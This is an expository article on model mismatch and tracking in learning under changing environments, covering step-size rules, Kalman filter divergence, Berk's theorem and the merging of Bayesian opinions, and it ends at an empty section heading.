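# Model mismatch between a learner and a changing environment: when tracking can and cannot be guaranteed

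## What do learner, environment and tracking mean?

Model mismatch is a gap between the process that generates data and the processes that a learning algorithm can represent. The gap matters most when the data-generating process changes over time, because an algorithm built for a fixed world may keep refining an outdated answer. Statisticians, control engineers, economists and machine-learning researchers have studied the problem, often under different names, but they need only a few terms to describe it.

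A learner is a rule that turns past observations into an estimate, a prediction or an action, and updates that output as new data arrive. The environment is whatever generates the observations, sometimes in response to the learner's actions. The target is the quantity the learner should output at a given moment, such as the current value of a parameter or the best action today. Zhu (2020), in *Error Bounds and Applications for Stochastic Approximation with Non-Decaying Gain*, gives the example of an agent that follows a submarine using noisy sensor readings. The target is the submarine's current coordinates, which keep changing as the readings come in. Tracking here means staying close enough for the agent's sensor to detect the submarine.

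### The recursive update

A great many learners share one form:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (observation − old estimate)

In symbols, mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + αₜ(yₜ − mₜ₋₁), where yₜ is the observation at step t, mₜ is the estimate after that observation, and αₜ is the gain (also called the step size or learning rate), a number between 0 and 1. The difference in brackets is the old estimate's error, measured against the newest observation, and the gain is the fraction of that error the update corrects. A gain of 0 leaves the estimate unchanged, and a gain of 1 replaces it with the newest observation.

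Setting the gain to 1/t makes the estimate a plain average. The average of t observations is (yₜ + (t − 1)mₜ₋₁)/t, which rearranges to mₜ₋₁ + (yₜ − mₜ₋₁)/t, the update above with αₜ = 1/t. If the observations are 4, 6 and 11, the estimates are 4, 5 and 7. The learner needs to store only the last estimate and the count. A learner that weights all past observations equally, as this one does, is a static learner, and it is the right choice if the target never moves.

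A constant gain α produces a different average. Unrolling the update gives

mₜ = αyₜ + α(1 − α)yₜ₋₁ + α(1 − α)²yₜ₋₂ + … + (1 − α)ᵗm₀,

so the weights shrink by the factor 1 − α with each step into the past, and together they still sum to one. This is an exponentially weighted average. If the estimate after the first observation is 4, a gain of 1/2 turns the same three observations into the estimates 4, 5, 8, nearer to the recent 11. For a filter of this form, *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) gives the length of the memory as −1/ln(1 − α) sampling intervals, which comes to about 9.5 steps for a gain of 0.1. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* has a homely case for such weighting: the price of an item in a grocery store goes up and down from week to week but tends to rise slowly, so a recent price is a better guide to the current one than an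 old price is.

The choice between a shrinking and a constant gain goes back to the stochastic approximation scheme of Robbins and Monro, a method for finding the zero of a function from noisy evaluations. As Kumar, Borkar and Shetty (2018) recount in *Non-asymptotic Error Bounds For Constant Stepsize Stochastic Approximation For Tracking Mobile Agents*, Robbins and Monro obtained convergence with gains whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum. The infinite sum lets the estimate reach the answer from any starting point, and the finite sum of squares limits the accumulated noise. The gain 1/t meets both conditions. A constant gain violates the condition on the squares, so its estimate keeps jittering even when the target stands still. If the noise in each observation has variance r, the jitter settles at a variance of αr/(2 − α), or about 0.053r for a gain of 0.1.

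The algorithm cannot stay responsive without that jitter. Kumar and colleagues point out that if the gain keeps shrinking, the algorithm eventually becomes slower than the target and can no longer follow it.

The same recursion covers more than averages. In the general version, the learner updates a vector of parameters by subtracting the gain times a noisy gradient, which is an estimate of the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the old estimate minus the observation, and the update reduces to the formula above. This general version is stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Zhu notes that practitioners often train networks with a constant gain even when the target is fixed, because a constant gain is robust.

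### Bayesian updating and stationarity

A Bayesian learner starts from a hypothesis class, the set of environments that its model can represent, and gives each member a prior weight. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to one. For example, suppose a learner gives equal prior weights to two hypotheses, that a coin is fair and that it lands heads 80 per cent of the time. After one head the products are 0.25 and 0.40, and the new weights are about 0.38 and 0.62. Bayesian updating gives the recursive update again when the hypotheses are the possible values of a fixed mean and both the noise and the prior are normal. The centre of the posterior then moves by the update rule with gain P/(P + r), where r is the noise variance and P is the learner's remaining variance before the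 observation. With a very wide prior, the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so Bayesian updating yields the plain average when every hypothesis in the class has a fixed mean. A weight that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the data, so the learner can never give weight to an environment outside its class.

A process is stationary if its joint probability distribution stays the same under any shift in time. For example, a stretch of a hundred observations has the same statistical properties whether it begins today or in ten years. A weaker definition requires a constant mean and covariances that depend only on the time between two observations. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are stationary, but a series with a rising trend is not. A random walk, which adds a new random step to its last position, is also not stationary because its variance grows with time, although its steps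 can be stationary.

A stationary quantity can keep moving, as long as the statistical law of its movement stays fixed. For example, a quantity that random shocks push away from zero and that drifts back each time can satisfy the definition exactly. Because the law is fixed, the best rule for using past data is fixed too. Papers on learning often use the word more loosely and call an environment non-stationary whenever the target moves. *Recursive Experts* (Gokcesu and Gokcesu, 2020) separates static environments from drifting ones, which change slowly, and dynamic ones, which may change arbitrarily. Its example is estimating the mean of a normally distributed process. The sample mean converges to the true mean if the true mean is fixed, but fails to estimate it accurately if it changes arbitrarily.

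### Three senses of tracking

Tracking means staying near a moving target, but researchers define "near" in different ways. Here θₜ is the target at step t, mₜ is the estimate, and |mₜ − θₜ| is the distance between them.

Exact tracking is the strictest standard. It requires |mₜ − θₜ| → 0 as t grows, even if θₜ never stops moving. A learner can achieve this when its model contains the law by which the target moves. For example, suppose the target rises along a straight line whose intercept and slope are unknown, and the learner fits a line to all the noisy observations so far. The variance of the fitted value at the latest step is about 4r/t, so the error vanishes although the target keeps moving. Zhu argues that without access to that law, an estimate cannot come arbitrarily close to a perpetually varying target and can at best stay in a neighbourhood of it.

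Bounded-error tracking makes that neighbourhood precise. It requires

lim sup E|mₜ − θₜ|² ≤ B

for some finite B, where E is the average over the randomness in the data and lim sup is the highest level to which the error keeps returning in the long run. Adaptive filtering, the branch of signal processing that adjusts filters as signals change, mostly works with this standard. Vlaski, Rizk and Sayed (2020), in *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners*, prove a bound of this kind for a broad class of recursive learners. The size of B deserves as much attention as its existence. If the target always lies between −1 and 1, a rule that outputs zero for ever has a squared error of at most 1 and so passes the test without learning anything.

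Average tracking concerns losses instead of distances. Let ℓₜ(x) be the loss from output x at step t, and let θₜ be the output with the smallest loss at that step. Average tracking requires

(1/T) Σ (ℓₜ(mₜ) − ℓₜ(θₜ)) → 0,

with the sum running from t = 1 to T. (In a prediction task the learner commits itself before the observation arrives, and mₜ₋₁ takes the place of mₜ.) The sum is the dynamic regret, and the condition says that it grows more slowly than T.

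Regret also has an older, weaker meaning. Static regret, which Gokcesu and Gokcesu define alongside a dynamic version, compares the learner with the best single output in hindsight, held for the whole period. If a target alternates between 1 and −1 and the loss is squared error, the best fixed output is 0, with a loss of 1 per step. A learner that always outputs 0 therefore has no static regret, even though it misses the target by 1 every time. In *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues note that the standard definition of regret becomes inadequate against an adversary that adapts, because the best action may differ from step to step.

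The alternating target also shows that tracking and convergence can differ. Given noisy observations of this target, the plain average converges to 0, but its error does not shrink. The fitted line tracks the target exactly but does not converge. Exact tracking and convergence to the right answer coincide only when the target is fixed, and much of learning theory developed around that case. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that converging to a fixed optimal strategy is enough for a single agent in a world without other learners. When several agents learn at the same time, each one's best response changes with the others' behaviour, and there may be no fixed strategy to converge to.

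Exact tracking implies average tracking if losses have an upper limit and small errors add little loss, uniformly across steps. As the distance goes to zero, so does the excess loss. Its average over T steps then also goes to zero, because the bounded losses of the early steps contribute less to the average as T grows. The condition on small errors is necessary because, under a loss that equals 1 for any error, however small, a learner could track exactly and still lose 1 at every step.

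The converse is false. Suppose a learner is perfect except at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and the other square numbers, where its loss is 1. After 10,000 steps it has made 100 errors, an average of 0.01 per step, and after a million steps the average is 0.001. Average tracking holds because the errors become rarer, but they never stop or get smaller. If losses have no upper limit, the errors can even grow. Suppose the squared error is k at step 2ᵏ and zero at every other step. After about a million steps the average is 0.0002, but the latest error is the largest so far. Average tracking therefore does not guarantee bounded-error tracking. A bound on the error does not guarantee average tracking either, because a squared error that stays at 0.1 forever satisfies the bound but leaves an average excess of 0.1.

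The appropriate standard depends on how much harm a rare large error does. A shop that forecasts demand can tolerate an occasional bad week if its forecasts are good on average. The agent following the submarine cannot tolerate even one large error, because it may put the submarine beyond the sensor's reach. Kumar and colleagues draw the same distinction between fields. Work on online learning, where data arrive one at a time and losses add up, concentrates on cumulative regret, whereas tracking requires a bound that holds at every moment.

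### A target that walks at random

The simplest model with both a moving target and noise has two lines:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + ηₜ, where ηₜ is normal with mean 0 and variance q = 0.01

yₜ = θₜ + εₜ, where εₜ is normal with mean 0 and variance r = 1

The steps and noise terms are all independent of one another. Statisticians call this the local level model, and *Gaussian Process Kernels for Popular State-Space Time Series Models* (2016) describes it as the simplest structural time series model, though one that can fit real data. With these numbers, the target moves by about 0.1 per step and the noise is about ten times as large, so a single observation gives almost no information about the latest step. But the steps add up, and the target is typically 1 away from its starting point after 100 steps and 10 away after 10,000.

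Zhu objects to random-walk targets because their variance grows without limit, which few real quantities can do. Zhu instead assumes only an upper limit on the average distance between successive targets. Vlaski and colleagues keep the random walk but let the distribution of its steps change and have a nonzero mean. The strict version is useful for a first calculation because no fixed answer can stay near the target, so a constant output cannot pass for tracking. It also has a complete Bayesian solution. If the prior for the starting value is normal, the posterior for the target stays normal at every step, and the update is the Kalman filter. *Expected Kullback-Leibler-based characterizations of score-driven updates* (2024) gives the filter's equations for this model.

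Exact tracking is impossible here, even for a learner with the right model and the right values of q and r. If such a learner also knew θₜ₋₁ exactly, it would still have only one noisy observation of the newest step, so its mean squared error could not fall below qr/(q + r), about 0.0099. Under squared loss, this lower bound also rules out average tracking. That leaves bounded-error tracking and the question of how small B can be.

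With gain 1, the learner repeats the last observation, so its mean squared error equals the variance of the noise, which is 1. With gain 0, it keeps its starting value, and even if that value was correct, the mean squared error rises by 0.01 per step and passes 1 after 100 steps. A gain in between averages out some of the noise but relies partly on observations of where the target used to be.

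## What counts as a mismatch between learner and environment?

Even a learner with the right model of the random walk makes some error. The plain average makes more because it weights old observations as heavily as new ones while the target moves. This extra error comes from model mismatch, which can occur when a learner's hypothesis class leaves out change over time, part of the environment's state or law, or the effect of the learner's own actions.

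### Three kinds of mismatch

The plain average suffers from unmodelled change: the target moves, and the model treats it as fixed. One measure is the drift per step, for instance the mean squared step E|θₜ − θₜ₋₁|², which is 0.01 for the random walk. When the changes follow no probability law, researchers use a variation budget V, an upper limit on the total change in the loss functions over the horizon:

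Σ maxₓ |ℓₜ(x) − ℓₜ₋₁(x)| ≤ V,

with the sum running from t = 2 to T. Suppose the loss is squared error and all outputs lie between −1 and 1. When the target jumps from 1 to −1, the loss from output 1 rises from 0 to 4, and no output's loss changes by more. A single jump therefore needs a budget of 4, however long the horizon. A target that alternates between 1 and −1 for 1,000 steps needs 3,996.

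Misspecification is the wider term. The true environment lies outside the hypothesis class, whether or not anything moves. Take the learner from the earlier coin example, which considers only a fair coin and a loaded one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and give it a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the pseudo-true parameter, the closest member of the class. If the true chance of heads is p and a hypothesis puts it at h, the divergence is

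p ln(p/h) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − h)),

which comes to 0.046 for the fair coin and 0.061 for the loaded one. The unit is the nat, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. The fair coin is therefore pseudo-true. A learner that settles on it loses 0.046 nats per toss more than one that knows the true odds, for as long as the tossing goes on.

Unmodelled response arises when the learner's actions affect the data but its model omits that effect. Its size for each action is the distance between the observations the model predicts and those the action produces. For example, suppose a route-planning app sends a share s of drivers down one road. The trip takes 20 + 20s minutes, but the app's model treats the travel time as constant. If the app always sends half the drivers, it records 30 minutes every day and its model fits perfectly. The model's error is zero at s = 0.5 and 10 minutes at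 s = 1, where the app has no data. If the app instead raises the share a little each week, travel times climb, and the records look like those of a road that is getting worse. *Poincaré Meets Bellman* (Li, 2026) notes that an adaptive agent may itself generate a non-stationary process.

### Change and missing state

The same situation can often be described as either unmodelled change or misspecification. Suppose someone picks one of the two coins before every toss, the fair one or the loaded one with equal chances. The chance of heads then switches between 0.5 and 0.8, which a learner that assumes one permanent coin does not model. But the tosses are independent and each lands heads with probability 0.65, so they can also be described as tosses of a fixed coin outside the learner's class. No sequence of tosses could distinguish the two descriptions. QuantEcon's online lecture on Bayesian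 learning, *Merging of Opinions*, covers the general case, in which nature draws every observation from a mixture of two densities while the learner assumes that nature chose one of them at the start. The learner's forecasts stay wrong, and its posterior concentrates on whichever density is closer to the mixture in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

A changing environment can be described by a fixed rule if its state includes a clock. Let pₜ be the law of the next observation at step t, and add t to the environment's state. The rule "draw from pₜ, then move the clock on by one" is the same at every step, even if pₜ never repeats. The environment is still not stationary, because the clock's reading at step 1,000 differs from its reading at step 10. A clock that cycles is stationary if it starts at a uniformly random point. For the target that alternates between 1 and −1, the clock needs only one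 bit, which flips at every step and starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability. The target and the bit together form a stationary process, and a learner that keeps track of the bit can hit the target every time. A learner without the bit still faces a target that moves at every step.

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) gives a more practical example, an agent that predicts electricity prices in a market with two seasons. If the agent takes the season as an input along with recent observations, its parameters eventually converge, because the relation between inputs and prices never changes. In the same market, a smaller agent whose neural network cannot store both seasonal patterns does better by relearning each one when its season arrives.

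A learner could take this conversion to an extreme by giving itself a clock and a separate unknown parameter for every step. Its class would then include any sequence of changes in that parameter, but it would have only one observation per parameter, so nothing it learned at one step would help at the next. A clock or hidden variable is useful only if its values recur or follow a simple law. It also matters whether the learner can observe the variable. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) classifies changing environments by what changes, how the change unfolds and how observable it is. It treats observed labels for the current task and hidden change points as different inference problems, and recurring regimes and one-way declines as different memory problems.

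Adding the action to the model's inputs fixes an unmodelled response in much the same way, except that the learner itself decides which values of that input it observes.

### Non-stationarity relative to an agent

If the same market can converge for one agent and keep changing for another, the word "non-stationary" describes a pair, an environment and a learner. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, define it that way. Let Xₜ be the observation at step t and Uₜ the agent state, everything the agent retains of the past. The environment is non-stationary with respect to the agent if

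lim sup I(Xₜ₊₁ ; Xₜ₊₂, Xₜ₊₃, … | Uₜ) > 0 as t → ∞.

The symbol I stands for conditional mutual information. Here it measures how much, on average, the next observation reduces uncertainty about everything after it once Uₜ is known, in nats. The condition holds if new observations never stop providing information about the future that the agent state lacks.

For example, suppose either the fair or the loaded coin is chosen at the start, with equal probability, and used for every toss. An agent that remembers every toss eventually knows which coin it is, so the next toss adds almost nothing and the quantity goes to zero. For an agent with no memory, the next toss carries 0.051 nats of information about the future at every step. The process is stationary in the ordinary sense, but by this definition it is non-stationary for the agent with no memory.

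Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues point out that most environments in the literature are non-stationary even for an agent that retains its whole history. In Permuted MNIST, for example, a network classifies images of handwritten digits whose pixels are shuffled in a new way for each task, and no record of earlier shuffles reveals the next one. They argue for environments that only an unlimited agent could master. Their example is Rule 110, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update by the same rule, based on their own value and those of their two neighbours. In their simulation, the agent observes 16 of the row's 32 cells. The rule never changes, but the unobserved cells keep influencing the observed ones, and this influence matters more the further ahead the agent has to predict.

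This definition of non-stationarity is broader than the usual one. Take a chain of bits in which each bit differs from the last with probability 0.1, and a learner that knows this rule exactly and has unlimited memory. The next bit still provides 0.146 nats of information about later bits that the past does not, so the chain counts as non-stationary for this learner. A positive value therefore shows that the learner must keep updating its state, but not that its model is wrong.

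### Change alone is no mismatch

A target can move for ever without any mismatch. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues analyse a target that follows θₜ₊₁ = ηθₜ + Vₜ₊₁, where η is a constant below 1 and the random shock V has variance 1 − η². The pull towards zero balances the shocks, so the target's variance stays at 1. Its mean squared step is 2(1 − η), which for η = 0.95 is 0.1, ten times that of the random walk. A recursive learner with a suitable constant gain nevertheless eventually predicts as well as the past observations allow. A mismatch can also occur when nothing changes, as with the 65 per cent coin, which the learner with two hypotheses still gets wrong.

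A Bayesian learner can prepare for change by including hypotheses that describe it, and the price of doing so is small. Let the class contain the laws P₁, P₂, … with prior weights w₁, w₂, …. The probability that the learner assigns to a whole sequence y is the weighted sum M(y) = Σ wₖPₖ(y). No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them, and M(y) ≥ wⱼPⱼ(y) for every member j. Taking negative logarithms gives

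−ln M(y) ≤ −ln Pⱼ(y) + ln(1/wⱼ).

The probability M(y) that the mixture assigns to a sequence y is the product of its one-step forecasts along y, so −ln M(y) is the learner's total log loss. By the Bayesian mixture inequality, this loss exceeds that of any member j by at most ln(1/wⱼ) over any horizon, where wⱼ is the member's prior weight. The bound holds for every individual sequence, whatever process produced it. With a million equally weighted hypotheses, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any one of them by at most 13.8 nats, however long the sequence.

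The derivation also allows hypotheses in which the environment changes. For example, the learner could add a third hypothesis to the fair and loaded coins, that the coin is fair on odd tosses and loaded on even ones, and give each hypothesis a weight of 1/3. If the coins do alternate, the learner's total loss is at most ln 3, or 1.10 nats, more than that of someone who knew the pattern from the start. Without the third hypothesis, the learner can do no better than settle on the fair coin, and its extra loss averages 0.096 nats per toss, or about 96 nats over 1,000 tosses.

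Averaging the inequality over the prior replaces ln(1/wⱼ) with the entropy of the unknown target. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues state that over T steps, an optimal agent's average regret relative to an agent that knows the target is at most this entropy divided by T. For a fixed target with finite entropy, the bound goes to zero as T grows. But suppose the fair and loaded coins change places with probability 0.01 before every toss, and the target is the whole sequence of coins. Every toss adds 0.056 nats to the entropy of that sequence, so the bound stays near 0.056 per toss no matter how many tosses the learner sees. The law of the switching, however, is a single hypothesis. If a learner includes it with weight w, its total loss is at most ln(1/w) more than that of someone who knows the law but cannot see the coins.

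### Merging of opinions

The mixture inequality limits total loss but does not guarantee that the learner's forecasts approach the true ones. Let Q be the true law of the whole infinite sequence and P the learner's. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that the forecasts converge if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. With probability one under Q, the total variation distance between the two conditional distributions of the entire future then goes to zero as data accumulate. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event.

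A positive prior weight on Q is enough to meet the condition. If the weight is w, the mixture gives every event at least w times its true probability, so it cannot rule out anything that Q allows. The proof, which QuantEcon sets out in full, follows the ratio Zₙ of the probability of the first n observations under Q to their probability under P. By the mixture inequality this ratio never exceeds 1/w. It is also a martingale under P, which means that its expected next value equals its current value, and a bounded martingale settles down to a limit Z. The distance between the two forecasts of the future is

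dₙ = E(|Z − Zₙ| given the data so far) / (2Zₙ),

where E is the expectation under P. The numerator goes to zero because Zₙ converges, and on the sequences that Q generates the denominator stays away from zero.

The proof does not assume that the observations are independent or that the process is stationary, so Q can be the law of a process that never stops changing. In an example from Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, there is a fixed probability before each toss that the coin is replaced by a new one, whose bias is drawn from a fixed distribution. If a Bayesian gives positive weight to the right replacement law, its forecasts merge with those of someone who knew that law from the start.

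The theorem does not specify how quickly the forecasts converge. A QuantEcon lecture includes a simulation in which a sceptic who expects mostly tails and an optimist who expects mostly heads watch coins whose bias is drawn from the sceptic's prior. The average distance between their forecasts was still 0.489 after 500 tosses and 0.299 after 2,000. The expected distance can also increase from one step to the next. In a small example from the same lecture, it rises from 0.200 to 0.233 after the first observation.

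Without absolute continuity, merging can fail completely. If one observer is certain that a coin lands heads 30 per cent of the time and another is certain of 75 per cent, each gives probability zero to the long-run frequency that the other expects. Their forecasts for the next toss always differ by 0.45, and the distance between their forecasts of the whole future stays at 1, its maximum. Merging can similarly fail for a learner whose class omits the truth. The mixture inequality still keeps the learner's loss close to that of the best member, but that member may give the wrong probability at every step, as when it predicts a fair coin and the true coin lands heads 65 per cent of the time.

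Failure can also be much milder. A learner that spreads its prior smoothly over all possible biases of a coin gives zero weight to each exact value, including the true one. Its forecast for the next toss converges to the truth, but its forecast of the infinite future stays at distance 1 from the truth, because it never gives positive probability to the exact long-run frequency. Drift can have the same effect. Suppose a learner is certain that all observations have mean zero. If the true mean at step m is c/m for some constant c, the learner's forecasts merge with the true ones, although it never updates. If the true mean is c/√m, its forecast for the next step still converges to the truth, but its forecasts of the whole future never merge with the true ones. The squares of c/m have a finite sum and those of c/√m do not, so in the second case small differences eventually add up to overwhelming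 evidence against the learner's model. For most purposes only the next few steps matter, and *Compatible Measures and Merging*, by Lehrer and Smorodinsky, studies a weaker notion of merging that covers only events in the near future.

Even full merging guarantees only correct predictions, not knowledge of the hidden state. Suppose someone chooses at random before each toss between a coin with a 50 per cent chance of heads and one with an 80 per cent chance. The merged forecast is 65 per cent heads every time. An observer who could see the chosen coin would forecast 50 or 80 per cent and gain 0.051 nats per toss on average, and no amount of past data removes that advantage. Correct predictions also don't determine what the hidden state is. If a learner gives half its weight to a single 65 per cent coin and half to the random choice between two coins, the weights stay at one half for ever,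 because both hypotheses assign the same probability to every sequence. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues make the general point that the predictive distribution is unique, but there is no unique way to split it into a prior over a hidden variable and a law that generates data from that variable.

Merging does not extend to actions that the learner never takes, either. Li describes two situations that have the same outcome if the agent waits and different outcomes if it acts. An agent that always waits can forecast everything it will ever observe and still have no grounds for treating the two situations as alike. Similarly, the route-planning app's forecast of 30 minutes is correct every day that it sends half the drivers, but the app cannot learn from those days how long the trip would take if it sent them all.

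## What does a learner do if it assumes a fixed world and the world changes?

A learner that uses the plain average is assuming that its target never moves. In the running example, a random walk with step variance q = 0.01 and noise variance r = 1, the error this assumption causes has an exact formula.

### The plain average on a random walk

After t observations the estimate is mₜ = (y₁ + … + yₜ)/t. Each observation is the target's position at the time plus noise, so the error has two parts:

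mₜ − θₜ = (θ̄ₜ − θₜ) + ε̄ₜ,

where θ̄ₜ is the average of the target's positions so far and ε̄ₜ is the average of the noise terms. The noise part has variance r/t. The other part depends on how much of each past step the average has absorbed. The step ηⱼ, which takes the target from its position at time j − 1 to its position at time j, is missing from the first j − 1 positions, so the average leaves out a share (j − 1)/t of it. The steps are independent, so the variances of these missing shares add up to

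q(1² + 2² + … + (t − 1)²)/t² = q(t − 1)(2t − 1)/(6t).

The mean squared error of the plain average is therefore

q(t − 1)(2t − 1)/(6t) + r/t,

which for large t is close to qt/3. The learner itself, starting from a very wide prior, reports a posterior variance of r/t.

| Step | Actual mean squared error | Variance the learner reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.129 | 0.100 |
| 17 | 0.111 | 0.059 |
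| 100 | 0.338 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 3.33 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 33.3 | 0.0001 |

The learner's estimate improves until step 17. After that it gets worse, because the error from old observations grows faster than averaging reduces noise. From step 301, the learner would do better to use only the last observation as its estimate. At step 1,000, the learner's 95 per cent interval extends 0.06 on either side of the estimate and contains the target about 2.7 per cent of the time.

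The learner's confidence keeps growing because the data have no influence on it. In this model the update of the posterior variance P is

1/Pₜ = 1/Pₜ₋₁ + 1/r,

so each observation adds the same amount of precision whether it agrees with the estimate or lies far away. The correct filter for a random walk adds q to the variance before each observation, to allow for the step the target has just taken. A learner that assumes a fixed mean sets q to zero and removes the only term that could make it less certain.

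The reported variance, r/t, is exactly correct for the distance between mₜ and θ̄ₜ, the average of the target's past positions, but not for the distance between mₜ and the target's current position. So mₜ is a very precise estimate of the target's average past position, which the learner's model assumes is also its current position.

Estimating the noise variance r from the scatter of the observations around their average would help the learner only a little. The target's movement adds about qt/6 to that scatter, so at step 1,000 the learner would estimate r at about 2.67 instead of 1 and report an error variance of about 0.0027 instead of 0.001. As t grows, the reported variance approaches q/6, or about 0.0017, while the actual error grows without limit.

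### Filter divergence

Engineers met this failure soon after they began using the Kalman filter to track spacecraft and missiles. The filter's model of the target includes process noise (q in the running example), which represents movement that the model's equations do not predict. Anderson and Moore (1979), in *Optimal Filtering*, say that a filter diverges when the error variance it computes stays bounded while the actual error variance becomes very large by comparison or grows without limit. Their example is essentially the plain average. The filter assumes a constant target with prior variance 1 and noise variance 1, and after k measurements it computes an error variance of 1/(k + 1). The target is actually a random walk, so the actual error variance grows in proportion to k.

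A constant drift in one direction also makes the error grow without limit. If the target moves by c at every step, the plain average lags behind it by c(t − 1)/2. With a drift of 0.01 per step, a tenth of the typical random step in the running example, the error is about 5 after 1,000 steps. The squared error grows with the square of time.

The learner's gain usually shrinks towards zero. At step 1,000 the plain average has a gain of 0.001, so an observation 10 units from the estimate moves it by only 0.01. Engineers call this data saturation. The filter has taken in so many old measurements that new ones barely count. The estimate may then settle far from the target, and Anderson and Moore describe such a filter as having learned the wrong state.

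The severity of the divergence depends on the target as well as the filter. Anderson and Moore point out that if any part of the model may be wrong, a bound on the actual error almost always requires a stable system, one in which the effect of a past disturbance dies away exponentially. A random walk is not stable, because the effect of each step never fades. The target from the last section that moves to 0.95 times its position plus a shock, with a long-run variance of 1, is stable. The average of its past positions goes to zero, so the error of the plain average settles near 1. This error is bounded, but it is no smaller than that of a rule that always outputs zero, and the learner's reported variance still shrinks towards zero.

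Divergence shows up in the filter's innovations, the differences between each new observation and its forecast. If the filter is correct, its innovations have mean zero, a known variance and no correlation with one another. Anderson and Moore recommend checking whether the actual innovations have these properties. For the plain average at step 1,000, the model implies an innovation variance of 1.00, but the actual variance is 4.34. Successive innovations have a correlation of about 0.77, because a target above the estimate at one step is usually still above it at the next. An engineer who plotted the innovations would see the problem at once. Bayes' rule does not include this check, because it only compares hypotheses within the class, and here all of them fit the record badly.

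Hagar (1973), in *Model Error Compensation Techniques for Linear Filtering*, called errors in the model of the target's movement perhaps the greatest detriment to the Kalman filter, because they cause divergence. The remedies that Anderson and Moore list keep the gain away from zero by assuming more process noise, giving recent data more weight, or setting a minimum gain. Some theory supports the first remedy. If only the noise variances and the initial uncertainty are wrong, and the assumed values are at least as large as the true ones, the actual error variance never exceeds the one the filter computes. It is then safer to assume too much movement than none. However, Fitzgerald (1971), in *Divergence of the Kalman filter*, showed that adding process noise to the model cures only some cases of divergence. Practitioners often keep the gain constant without changing the model. Park, Seth and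 Van Vaerenbergh (2013), in *Bayesian Extensions of Kernel Least Mean Squares*, call this a "hack", because it disconnects the algorithm from the static model that originally justified it.

### Berk's theorem

The plain average approaches the average of the target's past positions. Other static learners do something similar, and the general result starts from a theorem about data whose law does not change. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied Bayesian learners whose class omits the true law. He showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on a set he called the asymptotic carrier. For independent observations from one fixed law, this set contains the hypotheses in the prior's support with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. If only one hypothesis has the smallest divergence,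 it is called the pseudo-true parameter, and the learner becomes certain of it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to infinite-dimensional classes and gave conditions that determine how fast the posterior concentrates.

With two hypotheses the reason is easy to see. Each observation y changes the log-odds of hypothesis 1 against hypothesis 2 by ln P₁(y) − ln P₂(y). If the true law is Q, the mean of that change is

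D(Q‖P₂) − D(Q‖P₁),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The log-odds therefore drift towards the closer hypothesis at a constant average rate, while the random scatter around the drift grows only with the square root of the number of observations.

When the learner that considers only a fair coin and an 80 per cent one observes the 65 per cent coin, its log-odds for the fair coin rise by about 0.015 per toss on average. After 10,000 tosses, they average 152, with a standard deviation of 66. By then the learner is practically certain that the biased coin is fair.

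When two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the log-odds between them have no drift. Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles within the carrier. The same happens when a learner watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 70 per cent of the time or 30 per cent. Each head raises the log-odds of the 70 per cent hypothesis by ln(7/3), or about 0.85, and each tail lowers them equally. The log-odds therefore follow a random walk without drift, which returns to zero infinitely often and in between moves arbitrarily far to either side. The learner keeps switching forever between being almost certain of one wrong hypothesis for a long time and being almost certain of the other.

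### When the law itself changes

If the law changes, no single divergence sets the direction of the log-odds. Let pₛ be the law at step s. For independent observations, the expected log-odds after t steps are the sum of the separate drifts, so everything depends on the average divergence

D̄ₜ(h) = (1/t)(D(p₁‖h) + … + D(pₜ‖h)).

For large t, the posterior weight of hypothesis h is roughly proportional to its prior weight times exp(−tD̄ₜ(h)). Most of the posterior weight therefore goes to whichever hypothesis is closest to the whole history, with old observations counting as much as recent ones.

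Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, proved a theorem of this kind for a case in which the law changes because the learner's actions change. They average the divergence over the frequencies of past actions and don't require these frequencies to converge. They first write the likelihood of each hypothesis as the exponential of minus t times its average log-likelihood ratio. They then show that this average approaches the average divergence, uniformly over all hypotheses. Finally, they show that the total weight of the hypotheses whose average divergence exceeds the minimum by at least ε, divided by the weight of those near the minimum, falls exponentially in t. For finitely many hypotheses, the same steps work for a coin that changes by itself, provided that no hypothesis gives probability zero to either face.

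This conclusion is slightly weaker than Berk's because the posterior concentrates on hypotheses whose average divergence is close to the smallest, not necessarily on the one with the smallest. One hypothesis can be ahead at every step, but by a margin that shrinks so fast that the evidence for it never becomes decisive. Esponda and colleagues show that Berk's conclusion holds if the frequencies converge.

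The hypothesis closest to the whole history may never have been true. For a learner that considers every possible bias of a coin, the average divergence is smallest at the average of the past biases. When the fair coin and the 80 per cent coin alternate, this learner becomes certain that the bias is 65 per cent, which is wrong on every toss. On the random walk, the divergence from a normal distribution with mean θₛ to one with mean m is (θₛ − m)²/(2r). Its average over the history is smallest when m is the average of the target's past positions, which the plain average estimated precisely.

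### A coin that changes in doubling blocks

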